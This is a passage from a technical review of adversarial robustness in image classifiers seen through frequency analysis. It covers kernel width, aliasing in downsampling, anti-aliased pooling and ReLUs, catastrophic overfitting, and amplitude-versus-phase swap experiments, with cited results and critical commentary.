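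The perturbations' spectrum also changes while the architecture and dataset stay the same. When Ortega Caro and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 at different stages of its training on CIFAR-10, the early perturbations were large and mostly low-frequency, and later ones were smaller and higher in frequency. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training can also produce a convolutional network whose perturbations are mostly low-frequency. The kernels therefore influence which frequencies a network learns but don't fully determine them.

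### Networks with wider kernels

Tomen and van Gemert (2021), in *Spectral Leakage and Rethinking the Kernel Size in CNNs*, studied how a kernel's abrupt edges add ripples to its spectrum, letting through frequencies it would otherwise block. To reduce this leakage, they multiplied each kernel by a Hamming window, a smooth function that shrinks the weights near the edges. They tested six-layer CIFAR-10 networks with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

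| Kernel width | Ordinary kernels, unperturbed | Ordinary kernels, DeepFool | Tapered kernels, unperturbed | Tapered kernels, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 84.9% | 24.9% | 85.8% | 23.2% |
| 7 pixels | 83.4% | 20.1% | 86.4% | 32.6% |
| 9 pixels | 81.3% | 18.2% | 86.6% | 27.9% |

Widening ordinary kernels made the networks less robust. Tapering the kernels improved robustness at widths of 7 and 9, although a tapered kernel is effectively narrower than an ordinary one of the same size. Width alone is therefore a poor guide to robustness. The DeepFool attack has no fixed perturbation budget, so these figures show how often it failed. Tomen and van Gemert did not measure the spectra of the perturbations.

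Much wider kernels have since returned in large networks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, tested RepLKNet, a convolutional network with 31-by-31-pixel kernels. Adding noise to one frequency band at a time, they found that ResNet-50 was very sensitive to high frequencies, while RepLKNet lost at most 6% of its accuracy across most of the spectrum. To isolate the effect of kernel width, they trained a version with 3-by-3 kernels in the same way. Under fairly high-frequency noise, this version lost 10.6 points of accuracy, while the original lost 5.0. This supports the link between narrow kernels and sensitivity to high frequencies in a modern network.

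RepLKNet also withstood PGD better than ResNet-50, but the test that varied the budget used only five attack steps. The two networks also differ in size and accuracy as well as kernel width, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues did not report attacks on the 3-by-3 version. They also trained a smaller network, ConvNeXt-T, with kernels from 3 to 51 pixels wide. Its accuracy rose from 5.2% to 10.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, but they contain no adversarial perturbations. It is still unclear whether wider kernels make large networks harder to attack or only shift the perturbations to lower frequencies.

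## Aliasing when networks shrink their feature maps

A convolutional network turns an image into feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly each filter responds at each position. It shrinks these maps several times, usually halving their width and height. Detail too fine for the smaller grid then appears as coarse patterns, an effect called aliasing. Some researchers suspect that attacks exploit aliasing, because it would let a barely visible change alter the coarse content that a network depends on.

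### The sampling theorem

The sampling theorem gives the condition for avoiding aliasing. Sampling one period of a repeating signal at s evenly spaced points determines the signal uniquely only if every wave in it has fewer than s/2 cycles per period.

For example, the row 1, −1, 1, −1 has two cycles, more than a row of two pixels can represent. Keeping every second value turns this fine pattern into a uniform shift, 1, 1. The uniform row 1, 1, 1, 1 also becomes 1, 1, so the result no longer shows which row it came from.

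Blurring the rows first solves the problem. With weights (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), each pixel becomes half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, and the row wraps around at its ends. The alternating row becomes 0, 0, 0, 0 and the uniform row stays the same, so keeping every second value now gives 0, 0 for the alternating row and 1, 1 for the uniform row.

In terms of Fourier coefficients, halving a row of N pixels averages pairs of frequencies:

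X′[k] = ( X[k] + X[k + N/2] ) / 2

The row 3, 1, 3, 1 has Fourier coefficients 8, 0, 4, 0. Keeping every second value gives 3, 3, whose first coefficient is (8 + 4)/2 = 6. Without the fine wave, that coefficient would be 4 and the shortened row would be 2, 2. When a network halves both the width and height of a map this way, each new coefficient is the average of four old ones, one from the matching frequency and three from higher frequencies.

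A simple blur reduces aliasing but doesn't eliminate it. A three-cycle wave across eight pixels is too fine to represent with four. The blur above leaves 15% of the wave's amplitude, which appears as a one-cycle wave after downsampling. The blur also reduces a genuine one-cycle wave to 85% of its original amplitude.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, built an attack that exploits aliasing. Their toy system measures horizontal changes in brightness and discards every second row and column. A fine pattern that people can hardly see, with a budget of 16/255, drastically changed the system's output. The attack changes the pixels that the system keeps and uses the discarded ones to disguise the change.

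However, aliasing does not necessarily let an attacker do more damage within a given perturbation budget. In the four-pixel example, an attacker can add either ε, −ε, ε, −ε or ε, ε, ε, ε to shift both surviving values by ε. Both perturbations have the same l-infinity size. Under an l2 budget, the attacker can use a smaller perturbation by changing only the surviving pixels. The perturbation ε, 0, ε, 0 has an l2 length of 1.41ε, compared with 2ε for the uniform shift, but blurring first halves its effect. In this simple case, anti-aliasing therefore protects against l2 attacks more than against l-infinity ones.

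### Strides, max-pooling and ReLUs

Strided convolution is one of three common operations that produce aliasing. It applies its kernel at every second position, which is equivalent to running an ordinary convolution and then discarding half the values in each direction. The kernel could learn to blur, but the design doesn't require it to.

Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small window. With windows of two, it turns 1, −1, 1, −1 into 1, 1. This is the same as taking the larger of each pixel and its right-hand neighbour, which gives 1, 1, 1, 1, and then dropping every second value. The first step makes the fine pattern uniform, so a blur between the two steps is too late to prevent the loss. The network also has to blur before taking the maximum.

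A ReLU, the most common nonlinear step, sets negative values to zero. This adds fine variation to the map without shrinking it. For instance, it turns the one-cycle wave 1, 0, −1, 0 into 1, 0, 0, 0, which contains every frequency that four pixels can represent. It also creates waves too fine for the grid. If a ReLU acts on the smooth curve behind the original four samples, the result averages 0.318, but 1, 0, 0, 0 averages 0.25. The difference comes mostly from a wave with four cycles, which has the same value at all four sample points.

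### Aliasing in trained networks

Ribeiro and Schön tested whether networks learn to blur feature maps before shrinking them in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (2021). They examined the seven points at which ResNet34, an ImageNet classifier, shrinks its feature maps. They called a coefficient of the smaller map aliased if a wave too fine for that map contributed significantly to it. The threshold for significance was a tenth of the largest coefficient. About half of all coefficients were aliased, and most of these mixed several waves.

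Aliasing did not seem to cause ordinary mistakes, since correctly and incorrectly classified images showed almost the same amount of it. In another experiment, a small network told apart 400 wave patterns of different frequencies with 99.2% accuracy, although more than half of its coefficients were aliased. Adding channels, the separate feature maps within a layer, helped with this task, but adding depth did not.

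Extra channels may help because each can keep different pixels. Suppose one channel keeps the first and third pixels of a row and another keeps the second and fourth. The row 1, −1, 1, −1 becomes 1, 1 in the first channel and −1, −1 in the second, while the uniform row 1, 1, 1, 1 becomes 1, 1 in both. The two channels together therefore still distinguish the rows, even though each is aliased.

Ribeiro and Schön also attacked ResNet34 with 100 steps of PGD. The share of aliased coefficients rose only slightly, so they doubt that aliasing is the main weakness that adversarial perturbations exploit. But this is weak evidence, because a perturbation could change the value of an already aliased coefficient without changing their count.

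In *Aliasing coincides with CNNs vulnerability towards adversarial attacks*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2022) compared aliasing in adversarially trained and ordinary networks. They shrank each feature map in the ordinary way, and again after removing every frequency too high for the smaller grid. They measured aliasing as the sum of the absolute differences between the two resulting spectra, which is zero when there is no aliasing. The adversarially trained networks had significantly less aliasing.

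One weakness of this measure is that halving every value in a feature map halves the score. *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) avoids this by dividing the power above the sampling limit by the total power. It finds that networks that label every pixel of an image are less accurate when this ratio is higher.

Even a perfect measure of aliasing would leave the direction of causation between aliasing and vulnerability unclear. Yin and colleagues showed with heat maps that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to high frequencies, so the feature maps of adversarially trained networks may contain less fine detail to alias. To test for causation, researchers have to change the aliasing directly.

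### FrequencyLowCut pooling

Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, replaced the steps that shrink feature maps with one that is free of aliasing:

1. Compute the Fourier transform of the feature map.
2. Move the low frequencies to the centre and crop the spectrum to half its width and height.
3. Transform the cropped spectrum back, which gives a map of half the width and height.

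This turns 3, 1, 3, 1 into 2, 2 and removes 1, −1, 1, −1 completely. It removes all frequencies above the limit, whereas a small blur leaves some.

With standard training on CIFAR-10, the new pooling raised accuracy under PGD with a budget of 1/255 only from 7.2% to 10.0%, and slightly lowered accuracy on unperturbed images, from 95.1% to 94.7%. Grabinski and colleagues accept that removing aliasing is not enough by itself to make a network robust.

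The large effect came in single-step adversarial training, which uses the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues because it requires much less computation than PGD. During this training, a reasonably robust network can suddenly drop to 0% accuracy under PGD while still withstanding the one-step attack. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this "catastrophic overfitting" and proposed stopping training when PGD accuracy on a batch of training images suddenly falls.

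Grabinski and colleagues found that aliasing increases at the same time as this collapse. They then trained networks with several kinds of pooling at a budget of 8/255. The table shows accuracy for PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack, in the last column, is a standard ensemble of strong attacks that includes an adaptive version of PGD and a gradient-free attack.

| Method | Unperturbed | One-step attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
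|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8% | 90.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 82.9% | 61.7% | 11.8% | 3.8% |
| Blur before shrinking | 86.2% | 78.4% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Wavelet pooling | 85.0% | 64.2% | 12.1% | 5.9% |
| FrequencyLowCut | 84.8% | 58.3% | 38.4% | 36.7% |

FrequencyLowCut is robust under AutoAttack, although it looks like the worst method when judged by the one-step attack alone. Training with it took 34.5 seconds per epoch, compared with 115.4 seconds for training with PGD.

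FrequencyLowCut's advantage was smaller where training did not collapse or the alternative was better. On CIFAR-100, no method collapsed, and FrequencyLowCut raised AutoAttack accuracy from 11.1% to 15.4%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, its robust accuracy was 27.3%, compared with 26.2% for an earlier single-step method and 35.0% for a model trained with a multi-step attack. The paper labels the ImageNet test as AutoAttack in one place and PGD in another. Its results on CINIC-10, another ten-class dataset, are also hard to interpret, because accuracy was higher under AutoAttack (49.6%) than under PGD (36.3%), even though AutoAttack should be the stronger attack.

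### ASAP and spectral leakage

Cropping the spectrum, like other sharp cut-offs, leaves ripples beside edges, a form of spectral leakage. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023) reduce these ripples in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* with the Hamming window that Tomen and van Gemert applied to kernels. Their method, ASAP, multiplies the spectrum by the window before cropping it, so the higher frequencies fade out gradually. They also alternate the order in which the transform processes rows and columns, because small numerical errors otherwise shifted the image.

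They repeated single-step training on CIFAR-10 with three random seeds per network. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

| Network | Ordinary | FrequencyLowCut | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.1% ± 14.9 | 32.2% ± 0.7 | 32.7% ± 0.6 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 23.4% ± 16.4 | 29.7% ± 11.8 | 37.6% ± 0.2 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | 32.5% ± 0.4 | 33.2% ± 0.2 | 33.2% ± 0.1 |

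The large deviations suggest that some runs collapsed while others did not. A Wide-ResNet with FrequencyLowCut probably also collapsed in some runs, even though that pooling has no aliasing. The ordinary PreAct-ResNet-18 did not collapse here, although the same design fell to 0.2% in the earlier experiment. The collapse must therefore depend on more than aliasing in the pooling.

Grabinski and colleagues also tested ASAP without adversarial training. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a budget of only 1/255, ASAP raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 36.0% to 57.7%. But under APGD, the adaptive version of PGD, accuracy rose from 0.07% to 0.67%, so the stronger attack still succeeded on almost every image. They did not run the full AutoAttack on ASAP.

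### Whether aliasing causes the collapse

Results with larger perturbations count against aliasing as the main cause of the collapse in robust accuracy. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) reports that FrequencyLowCut pooling gave a robust accuracy of 45.9% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255 but 0.0% at 16/255. An ordinary network trained with PGD at 16/255 reached 29.2%, so some robustness was possible at that size. Removing high frequencies from the training images also prevented the collapse only at 8/255.

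The researchers also induced a collapse deliberately by adding a different low-frequency pattern to the images of each class, with a strength of 8/255, and training with one-step attacks at 6/255. That attack budget causes no collapse on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but here robustness collapsed around the eighth epoch. One-step perturbations then shifted from low to high frequencies, although the network still relied on the low-frequency patterns. High-frequency perturbations against a collapsed network can therefore result from the collapse, so they are not necessarily evidence of its cause.

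The researchers explain the collapse by curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes. To become robust, the network combines the easy added pattern with harder features of the objects, which increases curvature. The one-step attack assumes that the gradient stays constant, so it eventually stops finding errors. Without an effective attack in training, the network can return to using the easy pattern alone. The final curvature was 100 times that of a network trained with PGD. When the researchers removed the overlap between the added patterns and the original image content, curvature stayed low and the collapse did not occur. Fine detail can contribute to this process, but random patterns also triggered it.

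A less prominent result in the FrequencyLowCut paper fits this view. When Grabinski and colleagues added the output of ordinary, aliased downsampling to that of their own pooling, accuracy under PGD was 38.3%, compared with 38.4% without it, and the collapse did not return. A network may need only one path free of aliasing, or the new pooling may help for another reason.

In *Beware of Aliases*, Agnihotri, Grabinski and colleagues (2024) used a similar combination in networks that remove blur or rain from photographs. One path avoids aliasing and another preserves the fine detail these tasks need. The combination made the networks more robust to PGD with little loss of image quality, so robustness doesn't seem to require discarding all high frequencies.

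Researchers have also prevented the collapse without changing the pooling. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) attributes the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixels, and prevents it at 8/255 by adapting the norm of the one-step attack. Other explanations don't involve aliasing. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has lost most of the features shared by several classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, with the one-step perturbation acting as a weak trigger.

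### Anti-aliased ReLUs and pooling

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba changed the ReLUs as well as the pooling, and they did find sizeable gains without adversarial training. Their modifications come from the sampling theorem:

- **Blurred ReLU.** A fourth-degree polynomial approximates a ReLU closely, and applying such a polynomial raises a signal's highest frequency at most fourfold. The network therefore doubles the map's resolution, blurs it, applies the ReLU and returns the map to its original size.
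- **Quantile-adjusted ReLU.** Before setting negative values to zero, the network adds a constant so that at least 60% of the values in each channel survive. If the 40th percentile is −2, it adds 2 to every value, and a value of −1 becomes 1 instead of 0.
- **Anti-aliased pooling.** The network blurs the map, takes the maximum at every position, and blurs again before discarding values.

In symbols, the adjusted ReLU is

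QReLU(Z) = max( Z + max(−Z_q, 0), 0 )

where Z_q is the value below which a share q of the channel lies, here 40%.

The experiments used VGG-11, a simple convolutional network, and the deeper ResNet-50. The table compares ordinary networks with ones anti-aliased throughout, both without adversarial training. The PGD attacks used 20 steps and an l-infinity budget.

| Network and dataset | Unperturbed, ordinary | Unperturbed, anti-aliased | PGD 2/255, ordinary | PGD 2/255, anti-aliased | PGD 8/255, anti-aliased |
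|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 83.1% | 30.6% | 54.8% | 1.8% |
| VGG-11, TinyImageNet | 55.0% | 39.5% | 4.2% | 14.0% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 87.4% | 11.7% | 61.7% | 5.7% |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 66.6% | 48.5% | 4.0% | 21.8% | 0.3% |

The gains are large at 2/255 but nearly vanish at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, anti-aliasing lowers ordinary accuracy by more than 15 points. Most of the benefit came from the first two or three of the networks' five blocks, where feature maps are still large and image-like. The quantile adjustment did little alone but added a good deal to the benefit of blurring in ResNet-50.

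For the comparison with adversarial training, they anti-aliased only the first two blocks. The table gives accuracy under PGD at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and at the largest l2 budget they tested.

| Network and dataset | l-infinity, adversarial training | l-infinity, with anti-aliasing | l2, adversarial training | l2, with anti-aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 29.9% | 28.9% | 33.7% | 37.1% |
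| VGG-11, TinyImageNet | 9.5% | 7.9% | 20.6% | 33.6% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 42.1% | 39.5% | 22.3% | 38.3% |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 18.8% | 15.5% | 26.3% | 47.1% |

Anti-aliasing improved robustness to l2 attacks in every case but slightly reduced it against l-infinity attacks. One possible reason, illustrated by the four-pixel example, is that aliasing lets an attacker use a perturbation with a smaller l2 norm but doesn't increase the effect of a given maximum change per pixel. The adversarial training also used l-infinity attacks, which left more room for improvement against l2 attacks.

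Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba did not use AutoAttack. They argue that PGD is a strong enough test because their modifications are fully differentiable, so it can compute exact gradients. But even exact gradients can point in directions that don't help the attack. On TinyImageNet, the combined ResNet-50's accuracy under l2 PGD fell only from 55.0% to 47.1% as the budget quadrupled. The model could be robust, or PGD could have failed to find the errors in 20 steps. An attack that doesn't use gradients would help to tell which.

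### Smoothing and shift invariance

Even if the gains are real, they may not come from reduced aliasing. Blurring with weights (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) cuts the variance of random noise to 37.5%, and some of the noise it removes is at frequencies too low to alias. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) proves a general noise-reduction result for Gaussian noise and anti-aliased downsampling, but adversarial perturbations are not random. The quantile-adjusted ReLU may also help by letting more values through unchanged, which makes the network closer to linear.

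As a partial check, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba blurred only the input image. ResNet-50 then reached 29.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, well below the 61.7% it reached with full anti-aliasing. Blurring the input is therefore not enough, but the test doesn't separate the effect of reducing aliasing from that of smoothing inside the network. FrequencyLowCut pooling comes closer to isolating the effect of aliasing because it removes all aliasing from the downsampling steps without blurring the frequencies it keeps. With standard training, its benefit was only about three points at 1/255. Much of Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's larger gain probably comes from their changes to the ReLUs or from the extra smoothing.

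Aliasing could still contribute to vulnerability by making a layer less stable. A layer that stretches some signals strongly can amplify a small perturbation. *Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) derives limits on how much a strided convolution with a one-dimensional kernel can stretch or shrink a signal, and relates these limits to aliasing. It suggests suppressing aliasing during training to stabilise the layers.

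Anti-aliasing was originally meant to keep a network's answer the same when the image shifts slightly. With FrequencyLowCut pooling, the share of answers unchanged by shifts rose from 86.5% to 94.5%. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) uses alias-free steps and a modified attention mechanism to make a transformer more robust to adversarial translations, which are shifts chosen to cause an error. Robustness to these shifts is different from robustness to small changes in pixel values.

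Robustness to shifts can conflict with adversarial robustness. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) proves that a linear classifier that gives every shifted copy of an image the same label can use only the image's average brightness. An ordinary linear classifier can separate a white dot from a black dot on a grey background by comparing the dots directly, and an attacker needs a perturbation with an l2 length of about 1 to fool it. A shift-invariant linear classifier has to rely on the tiny difference in average brightness, so a length of about 1/√d is enough for an image with d pixels, which is 0.036 for a 28-by-28 image.

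Singla and colleagues found the same tendency in networks trained on MNIST. As they varied the padding around the image, the share of predictions that stayed the same under shifts rose from 18% to 98%, and robustness to PGD fell. So if anti-aliasing makes a network more robust to small perturbations, shift invariance is unlikely to be the reason.

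## Reliance on amplitude and phase

The Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Shifting the image changes the phases but not the amplitudes. Amplitude and phase offer another way to divide the information in an image, besides low and high frequencies. Some researchers argue that people recognise objects mostly from phase, while convolutional networks depend too much on amplitude.

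### Amplitude, phase and edges

Each Fourier coefficient F combines a wave's amplitude A with its phase P:

F = A · e^(iP)

The amplitudes of all the waves make up the amplitude spectrum, and their phases make up the phase spectrum. The table shows both spectra for a row with one bright pixel, before and after that pixel moves one place to the right.

| Pixels | Coefficients | Amplitudes | Phases |
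|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0°, 0°, 0°, 0° |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, −i, −1, i | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0°, −90°, 180°, 90° |

The move changes three of the phases and none of the amplitudes, so the amplitudes alone don't show which pixel is bright.

Edges also depend on phase. The row 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 has a sharp edge in the middle. Apart from its average brightness, it consists of a one-cycle wave and a three-cycle wave that line up at the edge. Shifting the phase of the three-cycle wave by 180° changes the row to about 0.5, 1.2, 1.2, 0.5, 0.5, −0.2, −0.2, 0.5. The amplitudes are the same, but the two middle pixels are now equal, so the edge between them is gone.

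The distinction between amplitude and phase is separate from the distinction between low and high frequencies. Every wave, coarse or fine, has both an amplitude and a phase, and a sharp edge needs the right phases at both low and high frequencies, so a network that relied mostly on phase could still depend on fine detail.

Such a network could also be easy to attack. Suppose an image has a coarse wave with a coefficient of 8 and a fine wave with a coefficient of 1, and a perturbation adds i to each. The coarse wave's phase turns by 7°, while the fine wave's turns by 45°.

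### Swap tests with people

In a swap test, researchers combine the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, did this with two photographs, in both directions. Each result looked like the photograph that supplied the phases. Setting all the amplitudes to 1 also left a recognisable picture, but setting all the phases to zero did not.

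A row of four pixels shows the same effect. The row 9, 3, 1, 3 has amplitudes of 16, 8, 4 and 8. Combining these with the phases of the row 0, 1, 0, 0 gives 3, 9, 3, 1. The bright spot is in the second position, as in the row that supplied the phases, and only its blurred outline comes from the first row.

Wichmann and colleagues (2006) point out that most natural images have similar amplitude spectra, so swapping these spectra between images changes little. Oppenheim and Lim give a related explanation for the picture with equal amplitudes. Setting every amplitude to 1 means dividing each frequency component by its amplitude, which strengthens the weak high frequencies and brings out lines and edges.

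They also suggest that this works only if the amplitude spectrum is smooth enough. A strong regular pattern, such as the striped row 3, 1, 3, 1, breaks that condition. Its amplitudes are 8, 0, 4 and 0, and combining them with the phases of 0, 1, 0, 0 gives 1, 3, 1, 3. The single spot has disappeared, and the result looks like the striped row shifted by one pixel.

The importance of phase also depends on the size of the area that the transform covers. Oppenheim and Lim report that phase is important over a whole spoken sentence but relatively unimportant within short segments of speech. In images, the extreme case is a patch of one pixel, whose only amplitude is the pixel's brightness. Swapping amplitudes between two images patch by patch would then exactly reproduce the image that supplied the amplitudes. The early filters of a convolutional network cover only small patches, so a network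 could respond to the amplitudes within each patch and still be sensitive to the phases of the whole image.

People may need only some of an image's phase information. Piotrowski and Campbell (1982), in *A Demonstration of the Visual Importance and Flexibility of Spatial-Frequency Amplitude*, altered pictures of common objects and concluded that a visual system can work with very few phase relationships between frequencies. They also showed that certain phase relationships can make a scene unrecognisable.

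Researchers disagree about whether people need phase to classify scenes. *Image phase or amplitude?* (2004) argues that amplitudes alone are enough for rapid classification. But Loschky and Larson (2008), in *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization*, found that randomising the phases disrupted people's classifications, even when they only had to tell natural scenes from man-made ones.

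### Swap tests with networks

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, combined the phases of an image of a revolver with the amplitudes of an image of a jigsaw puzzle. The result still looks like a revolver to people, but a convolutional network classified it as a jigsaw puzzle. They showed similar reversals for a few smaller images and concluded that convolutional networks rely too much on amplitude. *PhaseCLIP* (2026), a method for adapting vision-language models to remote-sensing images, repeats this conclusion.

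However, the reversals are selected examples and don't show how often networks follow amplitude. A jigsaw puzzle's repeated pieces may also give it an uneven amplitude spectrum, which would carry a visible pattern into the combined picture, as in the striped row. The network could have been responding to that pattern.

In *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness*, Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2023) trained ResNet-50 networks on images that combined the amplitude of one CIFAR-10 image with the phase of another, then tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 92.7% when the training labels came from the images that supplied the phase, and 51.7% when they came from the images that supplied the amplitude. Amplitude therefore predicts the class far better than chance (10%), but phase predicts it much better still, and networks can readily learn to use phase.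 The experiment doesn't show which of the two a network uses after training on ordinary photographs.

*The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (Yıldırım, 2026) tested two networks, GFNet and PRISM2D, on about 2,500 pairs of ImageNet photographs. Both networks use Fourier transforms to combine information across the image. When the phase of one photograph's pixels was combined with the amplitude of the other's, the networks chose the class of the photograph that supplied the phase only about 14% of the time. Their other answers did not necessarily match the photograph that supplied the amplitude, because they could be any of the remaining 99 classes.

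Artefacts in the swapped images could explain many of these errors. Mismatched amplitudes and phases spread faint patterns over the whole picture. Pixel values can also fall outside the allowed range, as 1.2 and −0.2 did in the edge example, and clipping them changes both spectra again. Chen and colleagues say that people can still recognise the image that supplied the phase, but Tan and colleagues describe swapped CIFAR-10 images as heavily perturbed and hard for people to recognise.

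For a fair comparison, people and networks would need to classify the same swapped images. Researchers could also exchange amplitudes between two pictures of the same class. Amplitude and phase would then both come from the correct class, so any loss of accuracy would come mostly from artefacts of the swap.

### Training with Amplitude-Phase Recombination

Chen and colleagues also used swapping to create extra training images. Their method, Amplitude-Phase Recombination (APR), has two versions:

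- **APR-P** combines the phases of one training image with the amplitudes of another and keeps the phase donor's label.
- **APR-S** makes two altered copies of a single image and combines the phases of one with the amplitudes of the other.

The table compares them with standard training and AugMix, an earlier method that blends several altered copies of an image. Lower figures are better. The CIFAR figures are average error rates over four networks. The ImageNet-C figures are mean corruption errors for ResNet-50, relative to AlexNet, an older network.

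| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.0% | 55.6% | 80.6 |
| AugMix | 12.5% | 38.3% | 68.4 |
| APR-P | 19.7% | 46.6% | 69.3 |
| APR-S | 12.2% | 36.8% | 70.5 |
| APR-P and APR-S | 10.0% | 33.9% | 65.0 |

On ImageNet-C, using both versions reduced the error score from 79 to 55 on Gaussian noise, from 75 to 49 on fog and from 79 to 57 on lowered contrast. Using both therefore avoided the trade-off between noise and fog that Yin and colleagues found with noise training. The contrast result makes sense because lowering the contrast leaves the phases unchanged.

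Swapping amplitudes accounts for only part of the benefit of APR-S. When Tan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the altered copies without swapping any amplitudes, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 86.0% to 88.5%. Swapping the amplitudes raised it to 90.0%.

APR also helped a CIFAR-10 network detect images that belong to none of its classes. Chen and colleagues measured the probability that the network assigns higher confidence to a random CIFAR-10 image than to a random unfamiliar one. APR raised this probability from 88.1% to 94.7%, averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images.

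APR had only a small effect on adversarial robustness. When Chen and colleagues added it to one-step adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 43.2% to 45.7%. Tan and colleagues found that, without adversarial training, no version of APR gave a ResNet-18 more than 3.6% accuracy under PGD. Adding APR-P to PGD training barely changed robust accuracy (44.4% to 44.7%) but reduced accuracy on unperturbed images from 82.8% to 65.5%. Training a network to ignore amplitudes can therefore protect it from many corruptions while leaving it easy to attack.

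### Swapping spectra with adversarial images

APR takes its amplitudes from ordinary images, so they are not designed to fool the network. Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers*, instead exchange spectra between an image x and its adversarial version x′:

adversarial-amplitude image = F⁻¹( A(x′) · e^(iP(x)) )

adversarial-phase image = F⁻¹( A(x) · e^(iP(x′)) )

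Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. Each result contains only part of the perturbation. For example, if an attack changes a coefficient from 3 to 3 + 4i, a change of size 4, the amplitude rises from 3 to 5 and the phase turns by 53°. Applying only the new amplitude changes the coefficient by 2, and applying only the new phase changes it by about 2.7.

A ResNet-18 with standard training misclassified 99.9% of PGD images, 76.4% of adversarial-phase images and 37.8% of adversarial-amplitude images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern. Restoring the original phases of attacked images raised a standard network's accuracy from 0% to 47.8%, while restoring the original amplitudes raised it to only 13.4%. With an adversarially trained network, restoring either one raised accuracy from 46.8% to about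 70%.

These results count against the view that attacks on standard networks work mainly through amplitude. But the comparison is imperfect, because the phase changes may have been larger than the amplitude changes.

Tan and colleagues also used the swapped images for adversarial training. The table shows the 2023 results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with PGD at 8/255 during training.

| Training images | Unperturbed | One-step attack | PGD | Common corruptions |
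|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 82.8% | 60.0% | 44.4% | 78.9% |
| Adversarial-amplitude | 89.1% | 74.6% | 50.1% | 85.7% |
| Adversarial-phase | 87.4% | 72.0% | 46.3% | 83.8% |

Tan and colleagues attribute the success of adversarial-amplitude images to their unperturbed phases, from which the network can learn what objects look like. But adversarial-phase images also helped, even though their phases are perturbed. Both kinds of image are weaker attacks than the original adversarial images, and Tan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on weaker attacks can improve accuracy on unperturbed and corrupted images. Training on ordinary adversarial images with a smaller perturbation budget would show how much of the gain comes from weakening the attack.

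The gain in robustness is also uncertain. After training on adversarial-amplitude images, accuracy was 24.5 points lower under PGD than under the one-step attack, compared with 15.6 points lower after ordinary adversarial training. A stronger attack might therefore reduce the gain further.

The 2022 results were also mixed. Tan and colleagues trained a WideResNet on clean and PGD images, and replacing the PGD images with their adversarial-amplitude versions lowered its PGD accuracy from 46.2% to 42.6%. When they used one-step attacks in training, the replacement raised ResNet-18's PGD accuracy from 3.4% to 30.6% but lowered the WideResNet's from 45.7% to 28.7%. Without the replacement, only the ResNet-18 had suffered catastrophic overfitting, so the replacement may have helped in that experiment mainly by preventing it.

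### Transformers and vision-language models

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2022) compares separate attacks on amplitudes, phases and pixels at equal pixel error. Changing phases was mostly more effective than changing amplitudes, for both convolutional networks and transformers. The phase attack mainly distorted high frequencies when the target was ResNet-50, but low frequencies when it was a transformer.

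Yıldırım also tried the swap test inside networks. Hidden-layer values are usually real numbers, so the test treats a value's size as its amplitude and its sign as its phase. It combines the sizes from one image with the signs from another and lets the network finish its computation. When the swap was made in the last block, the answer matched the image that supplied the signs 91% of the time for ViT-B/16, a transformer, and 88% for ResNet-50. In ResNet-50, the swap has to come before the ReLU, which leaves no negative values.

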